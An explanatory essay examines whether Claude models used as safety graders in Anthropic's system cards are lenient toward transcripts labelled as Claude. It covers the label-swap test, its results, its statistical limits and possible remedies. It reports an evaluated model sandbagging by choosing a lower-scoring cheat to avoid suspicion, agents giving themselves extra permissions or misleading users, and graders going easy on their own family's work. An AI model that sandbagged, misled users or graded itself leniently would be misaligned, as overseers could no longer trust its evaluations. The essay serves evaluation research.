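Before releasing a model, a developer tests it in far more conversations than its staff could read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report published in September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, covers about 4,100 automated investigations of each model, most of them containing many conversations. Anthropic uses Claude models to read such transcripts and score the tested model's conduct. If those graders are lenient towards other Claude models, the scores will make a new model look safer than it is.

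A lenient grader would do the most damage where people see only what it flags. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked 1,000 transcripts for *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, for example to seem less dangerous. It scored each transcript from 0 to 10, and a researcher then reviewed the 20 that scored above 1 for sandbagging or above 3 for being concerning in general. One showed possible sandbagging. The model had found several ways to cheat and chose a lower-scoring one because a perfect score would look suspicious. Two months later, Mythos Preview checked 2,440 transcripts from its successor, Mythos 5, for sandbagging and flagged nine.

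### One transcript under two names

Anthropic tests its graders for favouritism by showing them transcripts of an AI agent carrying out an invented task. In some, the agent does something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. The prompt attributes the transcript either to Claude or to another leading model, and the grader scores the safety of the agent's behaviour from 0 to 10. Anthropic subtracts the average score under the other label from the average under the Claude label, so a positive result means leniency towards Claude.

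The test has four variants, which differ in whether the system prompt reminds the grader that it is Claude and whether the grader reasons before scoring. The transcripts really come from a small "Haiku-class" model that is not among the graders, so no grader judges its own work.

The results below come from the two cards already mentioned and Anthropic's *System Cards* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Opus 4.8 (May 2026), and Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026).

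| Grader | Card | Extra points for the Claude label, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | February | Measurable, especially with the reminder |
| Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | February | Under 0.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | April | Noticeable in three of the four variants, but less than in Haiku 4.5 |
| Mythos Preview, an earlier version | April | Under 0.1, not clearly different from zero |
| Opus 4.7 | May | Up to 0.4, in one variant |
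| Opus 4.8 | May | None measurable |
| Mythos 5 | June | None significant |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | 0.1, clearly different from zero |

The contents list of Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 has no entry for this test.

The bias has not fallen steadily. Opus 4.7 showed more of it than Opus 4.6, and it came back in Mythos 5.1 after two models with no measurable bias. A developer therefore has to repeat the test for every new grader.

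Anthropic's descriptions of the results are less useful than the numbers. It called the bias of under 0.2 points in Opus 4.5 and 4.6 "very marginal" and the 0.1-point bias in Mythos 5.1 "clear". This doesn't mean that Mythos 5.1 is more biased, because "marginal" describes the size of the effect and "clear" describes how confidently Anthropic can tell it from zero.

Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 showed more favouritism when Anthropic's system prompt explicitly connected the brand name with the model. The effect of this reminder fits the earlier suggestion that a brand name works as a self-label only if the model connects it with itself.

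For models from OpenAI and Google, the nearest comparison is Popov's filename test, in which the name of a judge's own model family changed its scores only slightly. Those scores were for writing quality, though, and a judge that shows little bias there could still be lenient about misconduct by a model from its own family.

### How much a tenth of a point matters

An average can hide a larger effect on the transcripts that matter. Let $q$ be the share of transcripts with an unacceptable action, $d_{\text{bad}}$ the extra points that the Claude label earns on those, and $d_{\text{good}}$ the extra points on the rest:

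$$\text{average bias} = q\,d_{\text{bad}} + (1-q)\,d_{\text{good}}$$

A clean transcript probably scores near 10, so the label can hardly raise its score. If a quarter of the transcripts contain an unacceptable action and $d_{\text{good}}$ is zero, an average difference of 0.1 points across all transcripts means a difference of 0.4 points on the bad ones. This dilution may not affect the most recent results, because Anthropic describes all the transcripts used from June onward as showing unacceptable behaviour.

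A small bias also matters more when a cut-off decides what people read. Suppose a grader gives whole-number suspicion scores and a researcher reads only the transcripts that score above 1. If leniency lowers the score by one point in a fifth of cases, the average falls by only 0.2. But a fifth of the transcripts that should have scored 2 now score 1, and the researcher never sees them.

When the same grader compares two Claude models, leniency towards the Claude name mostly cancels out because both models benefit, but it doesn't cancel out in comparisons with other companies' models. Anthropic concludes in its June card that Mythos 5 shows more aligned behaviour than other developers' models. If a Claude model did the grading and could tell which model it was grading, a bias too small to matter between Claude models could still favour Claude in that comparison.

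### What a clean result can miss

A positive result in this test is good evidence of an attribution effect, because the transcript is the same under both labels. But the test has no blind condition, so the result can't show whether the grader was lenient towards Claude or harsh towards the other model.

A result of zero is harder to interpret. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models, so the transcripts were probably close to Claude's style. A grader that recognised the style might ignore a label attributing them to another company's model. It would then be equally lenient under both labels, and subtracting one score from the other would cancel out the leniency.

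This is plausible because the best detectors in Desai and colleagues' tests nearly always recognised writing by Anthropic's models. Agent transcripts may be harder to recognise, since much of the text is commands and program output. Anthropic could check by rerunning the test with transcripts from a GPT or Gemini model. A larger gap between labels would suggest that Claude's style had been hiding part of the effect.

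Anthropic's stated reason for running the test is that a grader might *recognise* a transcript as the work of a Claude model and go easy on it. The test also doesn't measure that risk, because the prompt names the author. The September card calls the result "self-recognition bias", but a grader could score 0.1 without being able to recognise a Claude model's writing.

Recognition may become more common as models improve. According to *Section 7*, an outside summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic had models write fake user messages and then try to distinguish the resulting transcripts from real ones. Mythos Preview scored 0.35 above chance, compared with 0.19 for Opus 4.6, 0.13 for Sonnet 4.6 and −0.01 for Haiku 4.5. Because the task was to identify fakes, these figures don't show how often a grader considers authorship unprompted.

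The test also can't detect the leniency that GPT-5 showed towards its own patches when they appeared in its own turn, because another model wrote every transcript. This limitation matters most when a developer asks a model to check its own work in the same conversation, and less when an older model audits the transcript in a fresh conversation.

Errors shared by a whole model family are a bigger problem for audits. Suppose an agent deletes a user's files without asking, and a careful person would give it 3 out of 10 for safety. If every Claude model treats the deletion as reasonable and gives it 7, the score is 7 under both labels and the measured bias is zero. Anthropic had the older Opus 4.5 grade the audit of Opus 4.6, which kept Opus 4.6 from grading itself, but Opus 4.5 may well have learned the same wrong standard.

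### Outside criticism

Critics of the Opus 4.6 card raised concerns besides favouritism. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), reports that Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, was worried that Opus 4.6 itself or other Claude models did so much of the evaluation. Under time pressure, Anthropic had also used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for the model's own evaluation. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a commentary on the same card, describes this circularity as "acknowledged but not resolved", but also describes Anthropic as more transparent than any other leading developer.

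The self-preference test doesn't address this criticism. If a model left a fault in the testing software, on purpose or by accident, the fault could distort every score, whichever author the prompt named. In the second part of his review, Mowshowitz supports the release of Opus 4.6 but argues that Anthropic's process "is breaking down" and can't be relied on to give the right answer for later models.

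Outside groups, including the UK AI Security Institute, test Anthropic's models before release, which gives some protection against the company's blind spots. But Anthropic ran most of the Opus 4.8 evaluations itself, chose the transcripts, wrote the grading prompts and decided which results to publish. Since May, its system cards have included Claude's review of the alignment assessment, but Claude belongs to the same model family. An outside group could provide a stronger check by running the label test on its own transcripts, particularly ones that people had already scored.

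### Comparing the checks

A developer can reduce these biases in several ways, and each addresses a different part of the problem.

| Check | What it removes or reveals | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the author's name | The label's effect | Recognition by style, shared errors | Very little |
| Score twice with the labels swapped | The label's effect, and its size | Recognition by style, shared errors | Twice as much grading |
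| Use a judge from another family | Favour towards the developer's own family, and some of the family's shared errors | The outside judge's own preferences and errors | Reliance on a competitor, which may see confidential transcripts |
| Reword the transcript | Part of the style | Clues in the content, shared errors | Lost or altered evidence |
| Have people score a sample | Errors that AI judges share | Errors that people make too | Staff time |

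Hiding the name of the company behind a model from the grader should be the default, because the name is rarely evidence about whether an action was safe. Deleting a line from the prompt isn't enough, since an agent may introduce itself in the transcript or use a tool that carries its maker's name. The grader still needs to know the agent's role and permissions. Deleting a database may be fine if that is the agent's job, but a serious breach if the agent was only supposed to read it.

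**Swapping the labels** is more useful for measuring bias than for everyday grading. Averaging the two scores gives every transcript the same mixture of labels, but hiding the name achieves much the same with half the work. The number of transcripts determines how small a bias the test can detect. If the difference between a transcript's two scores varies with standard deviation $\sigma$, the 95% margin of error on the average difference over $n$ transcripts is

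$$\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With a standard deviation of one point, 400 transcripts give a margin of error of about 0.1 points, so a measured bias of 0.1 would be borderline distinguishable from zero. Halving the margin requires four times as many transcripts. Adding a blind condition requires another 400 gradings.

**Graders from different model families** may disagree for reasons unrelated to favouritism. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares GPT-5 and Claude as graders of whether a model treats opposing political requests even-handedly. Anthropic examined their disagreements by hand and found that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response politely avoided the request or argued its side with less depth and evidence, while Claude marked such pairs as uneven. Anthropic concludes that the two graders may weight parts of the same instructions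 differently.

Neither grader is obviously wrong, so replacing Claude with GPT-5 would change the standard as well as remove any family bias. (Anthropic also has an interest in how its own model compares.) An outside judge is more useful for flagging cases where the two graders disagree, which people can then read. It won't reveal errors that both families make, and when the transcripts come from several companies, it may favour models from its own family. A panel balanced across families, such as the one Awuni and colleagues used, limits this bias but requires more judges.

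Rewording text can hide much of its style, as Desai and colleagues found with peer reviews. But developers should not paraphrase some of the evidence in an agent's transcript. For example, "I removed some old files" and the exact deletion command can describe the same action, and only the command shows which files are gone. The developer can reword the agent's explanations and leave its commands unchanged, but some of the style then remains. Paraphrasing could also make an evasive explanation frank, which would hide the fault the grader should catch.

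Of these checks, only **human scores** can reveal an error shared by every AI judge. People make mistakes too, and may be unable to follow a long technical transcript, so the developer needs reviewers who know the subject. In Anthropic's sandbagging reviews, researchers read the flagged transcripts, which reveals false alarms. To find out what the grader missed, they would also have to read a random sample of the transcripts it passed.

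That sample needn't be enormous. If a share $p$ of the passed transcripts contains a problem, the chance of finding none in a random sample of $n$ is roughly $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on the share of missed problems:

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a researcher read a random 100 of the 980 transcripts that Sonnet 4.6 passed and found no problems, the true share with problems would probably be below 3%, or about 29 transcripts. After 300 clean transcripts, the limit would be about 1%, or roughly 10. For the 2,431 transcripts that Mythos Preview passed, the same sample sizes would give limits of about 73 and 24 missed cases. Reading random samples is therefore a good way to detect a grader that is generally lenient, but a poor way to rule out a few serious failures.
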